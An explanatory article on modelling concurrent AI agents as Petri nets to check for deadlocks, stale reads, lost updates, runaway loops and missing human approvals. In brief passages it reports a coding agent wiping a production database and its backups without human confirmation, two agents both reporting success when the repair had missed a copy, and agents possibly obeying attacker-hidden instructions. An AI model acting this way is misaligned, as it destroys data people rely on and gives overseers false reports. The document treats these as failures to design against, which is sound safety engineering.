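# Checking multi-agent AI deployments with Petri nets before they run

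## How a Petri net describes several agents at work

A Petri net is a mathematical model of a system in which several things happen at once and compete for resources. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens out of some places and put tokens into others. Engineers have long used Petri nets to study communication protocols, factories and operating systems. AI agents that work at the same time and share files and a budget form the same kind of system, so a designer can model them as a net before any agent starts. The designer can then use the net to check whether the agents can block one another, whether they can reach an unwanted state, and whether messages or tasks can pile up without limit.

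### What a deployment consists of, and why order matters

Each agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model proposes an action, receives the result and proposes the next action. The model only produces text, so the software around it, the agent runtime, carries out the tool calls, keeps the memory, passes messages between agents and logs each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this software an agent harness. A tool is any function that the runtime will run at the model's request, such as a file edit or a database query. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes two standards at the runtime layer: the Model Context Protocol, through which applications offer tools and data to agents, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents from different vendors.

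Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a setup in which one session of the coding agent Claude Code acts as the lead and starts several teammates. They share a list of tasks, each of them pending, in progress or completed, and a teammate cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. Every agent has a mailbox, a file that receives the other agents' messages. When a teammate needs permission for an action, the request appears in the lead's session for the human there to approve, and no other agent can consent on the human's behalf. A Petri net suits this setup because most of the things in it come in whole numbers, such as idle agents, pending tasks, unread messages and unused approvals.

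Deployments like this are now common. *CoAgent* (2026) lists Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor among the products that run agents in parallel, along with Kimi Agent Swarm, which coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. When agents act at the same time, the result can depend on which acts first. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding agents. Agent A reads a file of helper functions and starts to write a module that calls one of them. While A is still reasoning, agent B renames that function. Both agents finish their own task correctly, but the program no longer runs. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may reason for seconds or minutes while a tool call takes milliseconds, so another agent has plenty of time to change what the first one has read.

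A runtime can prevent agents from acting in some harmful orders. Anthropic's runtime locks a file when a teammate claims a task, so two teammates cannot claim the same task. It does not protect ordinary edits in this way. Anthropic warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's work, and advises giving each teammate its own files.

Trial runs are a weak test here because each run covers only one of the many orders in which the agents' actions can occur. Two agents with three actions each can interleave them in 20 ways, and three agents with ten actions each can do so in more than five trillion. Many of these orders lead to the same state, so a Petri net reduces the number of cases to check by recording only the number of tokens in each place.

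### The definition

The basic kind of Petri net is the place/transition net. In the notation of Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, it is a four-part object N = (P, T, Pre, Post):

- P is a finite set of places and T a finite set of transitions, with no element in common.
- Pre(p, t) is the number of tokens that transition t takes from place p when it fires.
- Post(p, t) is the number of tokens that t puts into p.

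In a drawing, places are circles, transitions are bars or boxes, and an arrow (an arc) runs wherever one of these numbers is above zero. That number is the arc's weight. A token is a plain counter, unrelated to the units of text that a language model processes, which are called model tokens here.

A marking M gives the number of tokens M(p) in every place at one moment. It is the state of the net, and the initial marking M₀ is the state at the start. Two rules govern all movement. A transition t is enabled at M if every place holds enough tokens for it, that is, if M(p) ≥ Pre(p, t) for every place p. When an enabled transition fires, the new marking M′ is

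M′(p) = M(p) − Pre(p, t) + Post(p, t) for every place p.

A transition fires in one step, with no intermediate state. Places usually stand for conditions or stocks of a resource, and transitions for events. In a model of agents, a transition may stand for a tool call, a tool's result, a message or a human's approval.

An enabled transition does not have to fire (Murata, *Petri Nets*, 1989). This rule matters for language-model agents because nobody can predict which action a model will propose next. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) assigns to each transition the set of agents able to fire it. An agent "can" bring about an action when it belongs to that set and the transition is enabled, but the definition leaves open whether it does so. A result about the net therefore covers every choice the agents might make among the modelled actions, sensible or not. The net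 also doesn't need a common clock. In *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems with Petri nets*, Adobbati and Mikulski (2025) call a system asynchronous when its agents act whenever an action becomes available, in no preset order. Agents that run through separate model calls work that way.

### One agent with a budget of three calls

Suppose an agent is either ready to act or waiting for a tool's answer, and may make three tool calls in all. The net has three places (*ready*, *waiting* and *budget*) and two transitions (*call* and *return*). *Call* takes one token each from *ready* and *budget* and puts one into *waiting*. *Return* takes the token from *waiting* and puts one into *ready*. At the start, *ready* holds one token, *waiting* holds none and *budget* holds three.

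Only one transition is ever enabled at a time, so the whole behaviour fits in a short table.

| Marking | ready | waiting | budget | Enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | 1 | 0 | 3 | call |
| M₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | return |
| M₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 | call |
| M₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | return |
| M₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 | call |
| M₅ | 0 | 1 | 0 | return |
| M₆ | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

The same information has a compact algebraic form. The incidence matrix C = Post − Pre has a row for each place and a column for each transition, and each entry is the net change in that place's token count when that transition fires once.

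| C | call | return |
|---|---|---|
| ready | −1 | +1 |
| waiting | +1 | −1 |
| budget | −1 | 0 |

Let y be the vector that counts how often each transition has fired. Since every firing adds its own column of C to the marking, any marking M that the net arrives at satisfies the state equation

M = M₀ + Cy.

After c calls and r returns, the equation gives 1 − c + r tokens in *ready*, c − r in *waiting* and 3 − c in *budget*. None of these can be negative, so c is at most 3 and r equals c or c − 1. Seven pairs (c, r) meet these conditions, one for each row of the table. The first two rows of C sum to zero, so *ready* and *waiting* always hold one token in total. This total is an invariant, which is a weighted sum of tokens that no firing changes.

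In this small net, every non-negative solution of the state equation is a marking that occurs, but this is not true in general, because y counts firings and ignores their order. Suppose two agents each send a message only after receiving one from the other, and both mailboxes start empty. If each agent fired once, each would use up the message the other had sent, leaving both agents done and both mailboxes empty. This outcome satisfies the equation, but neither agent can go first. The matrix also does not record when a transition needs a token and puts it straight back, as a call does under a standing permission. The entry in C is then 0, as if the call needed no permission. Murata excludes such loops whenever he uses matrix equations. So if the state equation has no solution for a marking, that marking never occurs, but a solution does not prove that the marking does occur.

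### Reachable, coverable, bounded, live

A marking is reachable if some sequence of firings leads to it from M₀. The set of all reachable markings is R(M₀), and in the budget net it has seven members.

A marking M is coverable if some reachable marking M′ has at least as many tokens in every place, that is, if M′ ∈ R(M₀) and M′ ≥ M. In the budget net, the marking with three tokens in *budget* and none elsewhere is coverable, since M₀ has those three tokens and one for the agent. It is not reachable, because the agent's token is always in one of the other places. Coverability is often more useful than reachability. For example, two agents can edit the same file at once if one place can hold two tokens, whatever the other places hold. As Murata notes, a transition can fire from some reachable marking if and only if the smallest marking that enables it is coverable.

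A net is bounded if there is a number k such that M(p) ≤ k for every place p and every M in R(M₀). The budget net is bounded with k = 3, and its places *ready* and *waiting* are 1-bounded. Because a net has finitely many places, it is bounded exactly when it has finitely many reachable markings. The budget net would become unbounded if we removed the *budget* place and made every call also add a message to a mailbox that no one reads.

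A transition t is live if it can always fire again later, that is, if from every marking M in R(M₀) some sequence of firings leads to a marking that enables t. Neither transition of the budget net is live, since both have fired for the last time by M₆. This is not a fault, because liveness is suitable for a service that should run forever, and an agent with a fixed budget should stop. Murata lists weaker grades of liveness. The weakest requires only that a transition can fire at least once, and both *call* and *return* meet that requirement.

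### An intended end is not a deadlock

At M₆ the agent is ready, the budget is empty and no transition is enabled. *PetriBench* (2026), a set of Petri net problems for testing language models, defines a deadlock as any reachable marking at which no transition can fire. By that definition, every run of the budget net that goes on long enough ends in deadlock, even though the agent has done what its designer allowed and stopped where it should.

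For agent deployments, a narrower definition is more useful. The designer specifies a set F of intended end markings, and a deadlock is a reachable marking M ∈ R(M₀) that is outside F and enables no transition in T. Gu and Zhu also take as given the set of markings at which a run is finished. They require that any transition enabled at a finished marking lead to another finished marking, so transitions may still fire after a run has finished.

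The designer has to specify the set F because the tokens alone do not show whether a net that has stopped has finished or deadlocked. Suppose the agent must finish by calling *submit*, which takes one token from *ready* and one from *budget* and puts one into a new place, *done*. The net now has ten reachable markings, and four of them enable no transitions. In three of these, the agent has submitted its work with two, one or no calls left. In the fourth, it is still ready but has spent all three calls without submitting. This marking has the same tokens in the old places as M₆, but this time it is a deadlock.

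A second agent can compete with the first for budget. Suppose the original budget net gains an agent B, which has its own *ready* and *waiting* places but draws on the same *budget*. The net then has twelve reachable markings. When both agents are ready and one budget token remains, both calls are enabled, and whichever fires first disables the other. If B needed that last call to release something A was waiting for, the order of the two calls would decide whether the job finishes. The net contains both orders, so an analysis of it covers the one that leaves the job unfinished.

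### Where the nets come from

Carl Adam Petri introduced the ideas behind the nets in his thesis *Kommunikation mit Automaten* (1962), which Clifford F. Greene translated into English as *Communication with automata* (1966). In 1969 Richard Karp and Raymond Miller, who were studying parallel programs, defined vector addition systems. Such a system has a starting vector of counters and a list of integer vectors that one may add to it, as long as no counter drops below zero. The columns of C change a marking in the same way, and researchers soon recognised that the two formalisms are mathematically equivalent. By the time of Murata's 1989 survey, which remains a standard introduction, one bibliography of the field had 2,074 entries. Researchers were also modelling software agents with the nets well before language models could act as agents. *Assuring Agent Interaction through Run-time Monitoring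 and Control* (Aldahash, 2023) tabulates eleven such models, which cover robots' tasks, agents' plans and the protocols of their conversations. Seven are for the design phase, and the table lists no method of analysis for three of those. In *Analysing Multi-Agent Systems using 1-safe Petri Nets* (2023), Adobbati and Mikulski gave each agent its own net with at most one token per place and joined the nets at the actions that agents perform together. They proved that the joined net behaves as the agents do in combination. Their method starts from a complete list of each agent's internal states. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, so a net of today's agents has to describe what the runtime can observe and count: calls, answers, messages, locks and permissions.

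## Which failures to test for when agents run at the same time

Checking a Petri net can rule out a failure only if the designer has described that failure in terms of tokens. The designer therefore starts by listing what could go wrong when these particular agents run together. Several experiments from 2026 show which failures to include.

### Agents that wait for one another

In the dining philosophers problem, which goes back to Edsger Dijkstra, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork first, each waits for a neighbour and nobody eats.

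Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, put language models in the philosophers' seats. In each of up to 30 steps, an agent sees who holds its two forks and chooses to grab the left one, grab the right one, release what it holds, or wait. An agent with both forks eats, and the environment then frees them. In simultaneous mode all agents choose at once, and in sequential mode they take turns. With five agents, no messages and 20 or 30 episodes per condition, the deadlock rates were:

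| Agent | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% |

No model beat random choice, though GPT-5.2's performance was statistically indistinguishable from it at this sample size. Identical agents that follow the same reasoning are more likely to reach for the same side than agents that choose at random.

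The rest of the experiment used mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that failed most. One round of messages before each action barely lowered the failure rate, to 86.7%. The rate fell to zero in 20 episodes with three rounds, and to 5% with five. It also fell to zero when a paragraph in the prompt told even-numbered agents to start with the right fork and odd-numbered agents to start with the left. With ten philosophers instead of five, the rate fell to 10%.

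Newer models have since replaced all five, and their rates may well differ. A Petri net of the table doesn't depend on which model the agents use. Suppose each philosopher can take the left fork, then take the right fork, then put both back. With five philosophers, the net has 82 reachable markings, and exactly one is a deadlock, in which everyone holds a left fork and no one can act. With ten, it has 6,726 reachable markings and still exactly one deadlock. The larger table made the failure rarer for Gemini but did not remove it. Taking turns doesn't remove it either, because five agents can pick up their left forks one after another.

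Hasan and BusiReddyGari define "deadlock" more broadly than is standard for Petri nets, also counting episodes that run out of time before everyone has eaten enough. Such time-outs explain Claude's 60% deadlock rate in sequential mode, where about 36% of its actions in deadlocked episodes were waits. A Petri net would show no deadlock in those episodes, because useful actions remained enabled.

If the net lets a philosopher put down a single fork, the net no longer deadlocks, because that transition is enabled even when everyone holds one fork. But nothing forces a language model to give up a fork. A designer who wants to rule out circular waiting should therefore model only the releases that the runtime enforces, such as a lock that expires.

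### Agents that act on outdated information

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides an agent's operation into reading, generating and writing. The paper lists five anomalies:

- Stale generation: an agent writes something based on an outdated value, as in Yang and colleagues' example of the renamed function.
- Phantom tool: an agent chooses a tool from the list of available tools, and someone removes that tool while the agent is still generating. The agent then calls a tool that no longer exists.
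- Causal cascade: an agent builds on another agent's result. The runtime later retracts that result but leaves the work built on it in place.
- Tool-effect reordering: an agent issues two or more effects in one order and the runtime carries them out in another. This matters most when nobody can undo them, as with payments and emails.
- Split view: two agents read different values of the same item because they read different copies of it.

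Khan wrote the first four as formal specifications. TLC, a program that searches a specification's states, found an example of each with no more than two agents. It needed only four states for the phantom tool.

These examples prove that the anomalies are possible, but how often they occur depends heavily on how the agents share work. In 300 sessions with gpt-4o, stale generation occurred in 1% of sessions where a planner handed over to an executor, in 35% where three agents processed a support ticket, and in all sessions where an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either wrote. Khan designed these workloads to provoke or suppress the anomaly and does not present the figures as estimates of how common it is in practice. Khan also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test.

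A lost update happens when two agents start from the same version of an item and the later write erases the earlier one. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) studies this failure using software that sits between the agents and their shared state. The software records which version of each item an agent has read and can reject a write based on an outdated version. When four agents wrote to the same item without this check, all 20 trials had silent overwrites. In a related test, only 10 of 40 contributions survived, as expected when only one of the four agents' writes survives each round.

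In another *S-Bus* experiment, four agents designed a data pipeline. Each wrote its own component and read all four, so no two agents wrote to the same place. Without the check, 590 of 639 writes were based on an outdated version of another component. With the check, none of 638 were, and the agents handled about 15 rejections per trial by rereading and retrying. Khan did not measure whether the outdated writes led to worse designs. The experiment does show that giving each agent its own files, which prevents overwriting, does not prevent stale reads.

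### Why database remedies fit agents badly

Databases have had methods for handling lost updates for decades, and an agent runtime might use these instead of the analysis. *CoAgent* tests the two classical methods. Under two-phase locking, a process locks each item before using it and keeps its locks until it finishes. Under optimistic control, a process runs without locks and restarts if something it read has changed in the meantime.

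Locking and optimistic control both assume short transactions that take little work to repeat. Agents work for minutes and read widely, often searching a whole repository before changing one file. Under locking, they therefore lock a lot of data for a long time. Under optimistic control, they may find at the end that something they read has changed. *CoAgent* measured the effect on ten pairs of tasks, each chosen so that the two agents would conflict. Without control, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Locking raised correctness sharply but caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after the other. Optimistic control caused 0.95 restarts per trial, was slower than running the agents one after the other and used 1.83 times as many model tokens.

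One pair of agents ran on a live cluster of services. Agent A had to repair services that were running a faulty software image, while agent B created a trial copy of one of them. Without coordination, B copied the faulty image just before A replaced it, A's repair missed the new copy, and both agents reported success. With locks, each agent held a read lock on something the other needed to change, so they deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The runtime broke the deadlock by discarding B's work. The run with locks took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other.

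Optimistic control and locking are also difficult to use on live systems. Optimistic control has to hold writes back until the end, but a change to a running cluster takes effect at once. Locking has to undo writes when it breaks a deadlock, but no runtime can recall an email. *CoAgent* instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and leaves the agent to repair its own plan.

Khan found lower costs than *CoAgent* did. Locking cost at most 1.6 times as much as no control with gpt-4o and 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A form of optimistic control added about 8% to model-token use on one workload and made no clear difference on the others. The amount of conflict probably explains most of the gap. The tasks in *CoAgent* conflict by design, and in a further test by Khan, the extra cost rose in proportion to the share of aborted operations, at about one repeated generation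 per abort. A lock that prevents a lost update can create a circular wait, so a designer who adds locks should test for both.

### Crowding and missing approvals

Agents also compete for capacity. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven Claude Code agents that shared one model provider's API key. Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, although the provider could have served all eleven one after another. In later simulations, five uncoordinated agents had no failures, while groups of ten or more had failure rates of 72% to 100%.

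Other failures involve what agents are authorized to do. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's production database and its backups within seconds while trying to fix a configuration error. The agent's credential was too permissive, and no step required human confirmation.

### From a failure to a question about the net

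Each of these failures corresponds to a pattern of tokens, and the pattern determines which question to ask. Names in italics are places.

| Failure | What the tokens show | Question about the net |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wait in a circle | Each agent holds one lock and needs the next agent's | Is there a deadlock? |
| Two agents hold one lock | A token in *A holds lock* and one in *B holds lock* | Is this marking coverable? |
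| An agent calls a removed tool | A token in *call planned* and one in *tool removed* | Is this marking coverable? |
| The runtime accepts a write based on an old version | A token in *outdated write accepted* | Is this marking coverable? |
| Too many requests run at once | With a limit of k, k + 1 tokens in *requests in flight* | Is this marking coverable? |
| A backlog keeps growing | More and more tokens in *unread messages* | Is this place unbounded? |
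| An agent acts without approval | A token in *deployed* and none in *approved* | Is any such marking reachable? |
| A loop has no exit | Tokens circulate but cannot get to *end* | Is there a reachable marking from which no intended end is reachable? |

The approval row uses reachability because coverability only sets minimum numbers of tokens, so it cannot require a place to be empty. A designer can often avoid this limit by adding a place for the opposite condition, as *tool removed* does for the phantom tool. For approvals, the designer would add a place called *not yet approved*, which holds a token until the human consents. The forbidden marking then has a token in *deployed* and one in *not yet approved*, and a coverability test is enough.

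Each place also needs a careful definition. In the table, *approved* is a lasting record of the human's decision. If deploying used up the approval token, *approved* would be empty after every legitimate deployment, and the test would report a failure each time.

### A loop that passes the deadlock test

A deployment can pass several of these tests and still fail badly. Chen and colleagues, whose analyser APSIS searches workflow code for known kinds of bug, report a multi-agent run that cost 47,000 dollars before anyone noticed. A bounded run should have cost less than 50 dollars. A research agent passed its results to an analysis agent, which passed its analysis to a verifier. The verifier always sent the work back to the analysis agent. The developer had written no route from the verifier to the end of the workflow, and the framework compiled the program without reporting a problem.

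As a net, the workflow has four places: *to research*, *to analyse*, *to verify* and *end*. One token starts in *to research*. Writing the token counts in that order, the only possible run is

(1, 0, 0, 0) → (0, 1, 0, 0) → (0, 0, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 0, 0) → …

The net has three reachable markings. No place ever holds more than one token, so the net is 1-bounded. Every marking enables a transition, so there is no deadlock. The analysing and verifying transitions are even live, since each can always fire again. Yet no transition puts a token into *end*. The fault appears only when the designer asks whether the run can still finish, that is, whether

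for every M in R(M₀), some marking in F is reachable from M,

where F is the set of intended ends. This condition is also part of soundness, a standard requirement for nets that model business workflows.

With different places in the net, a different test would have found the same fault. If each analysis also adds a token to a place *calls billed*, the number of tokens there grows without limit, so the net is unbounded. If each analysis instead uses up a token from a limited stock of rounds, the run stops outside F when the stock is empty, and the deadlock test finds the fault.

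Adding an exit from the verifier to *end* makes the condition true but does not guarantee that the run stops. The net does not force a model to choose the exit, so the verifier may still reject the work every time, and *calls billed* would still be unbounded. A designer who needs to limit the bill has to put that limit in both the runtime and the net.

Agents can also form such a loop without any written route between them. *CoAgent* gives the example of one agent told to set x to half of y and another told to set y to half of x. If the runtime notifies each agent of every change and each then repairs its own result, every repair triggers another and neither agent finishes, although both would finish if they ran one after the other.

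### Failures that no marking describes

A place/transition net can't show that an answer is wrong, because a token in *report finished* looks the same whether the report is right or wrong. It can't show contradictions between agents either. In *S-Bus*, Khan had four agents write to a single shared item about a subject such as a share portfolio or a patient record. Turning the version check on preserved more of the agents' contributions, but also their disagreements. A language model acting as judge found contradictions in all 90 results with the check on, and in 77 of 90 with it off.

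Whether outdated information matters also depends on the content of the change. If one agent adds a line to a log file that another has already read, the second agent's plan is usually still sound, but the tokens record only that the file changed. A designer can treat every such change as harmful, but this causes false alarms. The agents could decide instead, but in 5 of 100 trials in *CoAgent*, an agent received notice of a relevant change and misjudged it.

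A basic place/transition net can't represent timing either, because it has no clock. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that all eleven of their agents would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart. A place can count the requests in progress, but the net can't represent the five-second delay or a limit on requests per minute.

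## Modelling agents, simultaneous tool calls and shared resources

Once a designer knows which failures to test for, they build a net in which those failures could occur. Each agent has places for the stages of its work. Each shared resource, such as a lock, server or mailbox, has a place that counts how much of it is available. Transitions connect these places, because an agent often moves to its next stage by taking or returning a shared resource. Zhang and Liu (2026) build nets of ordinary concurrent programs this way in *CIR+CVN*, and most of their rules for threads and locks also work for agents.

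### One ring of places per agent

The designer draws one place for each stage of an agent's work, links the places in a ring with transitions, and puts one token in the first place. The token's position shows which stage the agent has reached. Each stage should be one that the runtime can observe, such as "holds the lock" or "waits for a result", rather than "has understood the task". Modelling only observable stages leaves out little that other agents could notice, because an agent can observe or change shared state only through tool calls, as *CoAgent* points out.

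Agents with the same role can share a ring. If eleven agents each have three stages, there are 3¹¹ = 177,147 combinations of stages, but eleven tokens in one three-place ring have only 78 markings. But because the tokens are identical, the net no longer shows which agent is at which stage, so it cannot express a rule that no agent may review its own work.

When a lead agent starts a helper, one transition moves the lead to its next stage and puts a token into the helper's first place. The lead later collects the helper by taking the token from the helper's last place.

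Two rings can also share a transition, which then fires only when both agents are ready. Alternatively, a transition in one ring can read a place in another ring without consuming the token there. Adobbati and Mikulski compare these methods on two trains and a controller that admits one train at a time to a tunnel. Both methods keep the trains from being in the tunnel together. With shared transitions, the controller takes part in every entry. If the trains only read the controller's state, a fast train can enter repeatedly before the controller withdraws its permission. In an agent deployment, a lock that the runtime grants works like a shared transition, while a status flag that agents look up works like reading a place.

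### Tool calls, one at a time and in parallel

A tool call becomes two transitions, a start and a finish, with a place between them for the call in progress. If the whole call were one transition, no other agent could act during it, and the net would leave out the period in which many conflicts arise.

Gu and Zhu also treat the start as controllable, because the runtime can refuse it, and the finish as uncontrollable, because the runtime can only record the result. In their example, an agent that releases software must not publish during a freeze, when an incident has halted releases. They first assumed that the runtime could stop a rollout from completing after it started, and found a safe way to deploy. But the deployment infrastructure completes the rollout by itself. When they marked completion as uncontrollable, that design had no safe way to deploy.

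Most calls need more than one finish transition. In the interface that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, a result can be flagged as an error, so the place for the call in progress needs at least one transition for success and one for failure. The interface also rejects any message between a call and its result. An agent that uses it therefore cannot read its mailbox while it waits, and its ring should have no transition for reading the mailbox at that point.

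A model can also request several calls at once. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* tells developers to return all the results in a single message, so the model continues only when every call has finished. In a net, this is a fork followed by a join. For an agent that runs tests and a security scan together, the arcs are:

- *fork* takes a token from *ready* and puts one each into *tests running* and *scan running*.
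- *tests finish* moves a token from *tests running* to *tests done*.
- *scan finish* moves a token from *scan running* to *scan done*.
- *join* takes one token each from *tests done* and *scan done* and puts one into *ready*.

The agent now has one token when it is ready and two while the calls run, so its total number of tokens is no longer constant. But a weighted sum, twice the number of tokens in *ready* plus the number in the other four places, always equals 2.

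With k different calls, this part of the net has 2ᵏ + 1 markings, or 1,025 for ten calls. If the ten calls are interchangeable, such as searches of the same kind, the fork can put ten tokens into a single *running* place and the join can take ten from a single *done* place, which reduces the total to 12 markings.

### Capacity, read-write locks and mailboxes

A resource that c agents can use at once becomes a place with c tokens. An agent takes one token when it starts using the resource and returns it when it finishes. An exclusive lock has c = 1, and a service that accepts five simultaneous requests has c = 5.

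A read-write lock admits either several readers or one writer. For three readers, the place *lock* starts with three tokens. A reader takes one and later returns one, while a writer takes all three and later returns all three. In the notation of markings,

M(*lock*) + M(*reading*) + 3 · M(*writing*) = 3.

If an agent is writing, the other two terms must be zero, so no other agent is reading or writing. Zhang and Liu set the number of tokens to the total number of concurrent threads. If a fourth reader joins the deployment, the lock needs a fourth token and the writer's arcs need weight 4. Otherwise, the fourth reader may wait in the net for a lock it would get at once in the real deployment.

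Agents can also deadlock if a reader may become a writer by taking the two other tokens without first giving up its read lock. If two agents are reading and both try this, only one token is left and each needs two, so neither can continue.

The designer models a mailbox as a place that starts empty. Sending a message adds a token and receiving one removes a token. If the mailbox has room for only K messages, the designer adds a place *free slots* with K tokens. Sending also takes a token from *free slots* and receiving puts one back, so the two places always hold K tokens in total. Murata proves that this construction gives the same firing sequences as a rule that directly limits the number of tokens in a place, provided no transition both takes a token from a place and puts one back.

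A place does not keep messages in order. Suppose a lead agent sends "deploy" and then "cancel". If the net has one place for each kind of message, the receiver may take the cancellation first and deploy afterwards. This is a false alarm if the real mailbox delivers messages in order. The loss of order can also hide a real deadlock. An agent waiting for an approval may be stuck behind a status report at the head of its queue, but in the net it can take the approval and continue.

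The designer can model every position in a short queue. Esparza's lecture notes *Petri Nets* (2019) describe a buffer in which each cell has a *full* place and an *empty* place, and items move from cell to cell. If the designer replaces each *full* place with one place per kind of message, the messages stay in order. A queue with three cells and two kinds of message then needs nine places and eight transitions.

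### Two agents and two resources

These rules are enough to build a complete example. Agents A and B each need the repository lock (R1) and the staging server (R2), a machine for trying out software before release. A takes the repository lock, then the staging server, while B takes them in the opposite order. Each agent releases both when it has finished.

The net has eight places. R1 and R2 each hold a token while the resource is free. A0 means that agent A holds nothing, A1 that it holds the repository lock, and A2 that it holds both resources. B0 means that B holds nothing, B1 that it holds the staging server, and B2 that it holds both. The six transitions have these arcs, all of weight 1:

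| Transition | Event | Takes a token from | Puts a token into |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | A takes the repository lock | A0, R1 | A1 |
| a₂ | A takes the staging server | A1, R2 | A2 |
| a₃ | A releases both | A2 | A0, R1, R2 |
| b₁ | B takes the staging server | B0, R2 | B1 |
| b₂ | B takes the repository lock | B1, R1 | B2 |
| b₃ | B releases both | B2 | B0, R1, R2 |

At the start, A0, B0, R1 and R2 hold one token each and the other places are empty. The net has no separate place for waiting, so if A needs the staging server while B has it, A's token stays in A1 until a₂ becomes enabled. A's call to the staging server runs while its token is in A2, so a₂ and a₃ also mark the start and finish of that call.

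The designer can check the arcs with four equations, in which each name stands for the number of tokens in that place:

- A0 + A1 + A2 = 1
- B0 + B1 + B2 = 1
- R1 + A1 + A2 + B2 = 1
- R2 + A2 + B1 + B2 = 1

The third equation, for example, means that the repository lock is free, A holds it (in A1 or A2), or B holds it (in B2). Every transition must leave all four sums unchanged. If a transition changes any of them, an arc is missing or has the wrong weight.

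This is the dining philosophers problem with two philosophers, and it can deadlock in the same way. If a₁ and b₁ both fire before either agent gets its second resource, neither agent can continue.

### How finely to divide the steps

The designer also has to decide how much work to put into one transition. This choice of grain can determine whether a failure appears at all. Take two agents that each read a file, change its contents and write the whole file back. In the coarse version, each edit is a single step:

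- *edit A* moves a token from *A before* to *A after*.
- *edit B* moves a token from *B before* to *B after*.

The edits can happen in two orders, and in both of them the second agent starts from the first agent's result. No marking of this net corresponds to a lost update. The finer version separates reading from writing:

- *read A* moves a token from *A before* to *A has read*.
- *write A* moves a token from *A has read* to *A after*.
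- *read B* moves a token from *B before* to *B has read*.
- *write B* moves a token from *B has read* to *B after*.

The four events can now occur in six orders. In four of them, both agents read before either writes, which causes a lost update. All four pass through the marking with a token in each of *A has read* and *B has read*. The test for a lost update is therefore whether this marking is coverable.

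The finer version is right for a language model that reads a file and then reasons about it. *CoAgent* points out that the old contents stay in the model's context after another agent changes the file, until the runtime makes the agent read it again or tells it about the change. The runtime may not prevent the conflict, so the net should include a lock only if the deployment has one. According to Khan, the agent frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI do not give an agent ownership of shared data that it is writing.

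Two steps can share a transition when no other agent can act between them in a way that affects the result. This is true if the runtime holds a lock from the read to the write, or if a server performs the whole change at once, as when it appends an entry to a list. Merging steps without such a reason can hide a fault. If one transition took both R1 and R2 for agent A, and another did the same for B, the two agents could no longer deadlock in the model. The model would be correct only if the runtime grants both resources together.

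The test for the lost update also relies on both agents reading before they write. *CoAgent* uses the term "blind write" for a write that ignores the old value, such as overwriting a setting. If B writes blindly, its token goes straight from *B before* to *B after*. A token in *A has read* and one in *B after* could then mean either that A's copy is outdated or that A read the file after B wrote it. The tokens do not record which happened first, so the designer adds a place called *A outdated*. The designer also splits B's write into several transitions, one for each stage A might be in. The transition for *A has read* moves A's token to *A outdated*.

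Khan's formal definition of stale generation uses the same steps, but it also requires the second agent's write to change the value that the first agent read. A place/transition net cannot compare values, so it raises an alarm even if the second agent wrote back the same value.

Dividing steps more finely makes the net larger. For two agents, the coarse version of the file example has four reachable markings and the finer one has nine. For ten agents, they have 1,024 and 59,049. Zhang and Liu's example of two threads that take two locks in opposite orders has 24 reachable states because they model every statement of the program. The net of A and B has only six, but both models contain the deadlock. Splitting a step makes sense only where something that happens partway through could change the answer to one of the designer's questions.

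### Free choice in place of the model's decision

The net must also represent the language model's decisions. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each step an agent takes as a random draw from a set of actions. The agent either calls one of its tools with some arguments or gives a final answer, with probabilities that depend on what it has seen so far. A place/transition net keeps the set of actions but drops the probabilities. Each kind of call the model might make becomes a transition out of *ready*, and so does finishing. When several transitions are enabled, any of them may fire.

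A test of the net covers every choice among the modelled calls, even if the model follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. Gu and Zhu use probabilities only to reduce how often the runtime refuses a call and the agent has to retry. In one of their examples, a badly wrong estimate of the agent's behaviour raises the expected number of model calls from 2 to 100, but the forbidden marking remains unreachable.

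The possible arguments to a tool may be endless, so the designer groups calls by their effect on the tokens. The net leaves out the wording of an edit, but it needs separate transitions for edits to a shared file and edits to the agent's own notes, even if both use the same tool.

(Petri net theory also has a class called free-choice nets, in which shared places have to meet a stricter condition. Nets with shared locks usually fall outside it. In the example above, a₁ and b₂ both need R1, but each also needs a token from a different place.)

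Free choice gives false alarms when the real system rules out a combination of choices that the net allows. Suppose code takes a lock only if a certain file exists, and later releases the lock under the same condition. If the net has no place for the file, it contains a run, impossible in the real system, in which the agent takes the lock and then skips the release. Zhang and Liu accept the same drawback. When their net lacks the data to decide a branch, it enables both directions, so the search misses no real state but may follow impossible paths. A designer can remove such an alarm by adding places for the missing fact, which in the lock example are *file exists* and *file missing*.

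Before removing an alarm, the designer should check whether the runtime's code or only the prompt rules out the bad combination. A restriction enforced by the code belongs in the net. If only the prompt rules the combination out, for instance by telling the agent never to deploy after a failed test, the transition should stay, because the model may ignore the prompt. The alarm may then describe a run that the model would produce very rarely, but that run is still possible.

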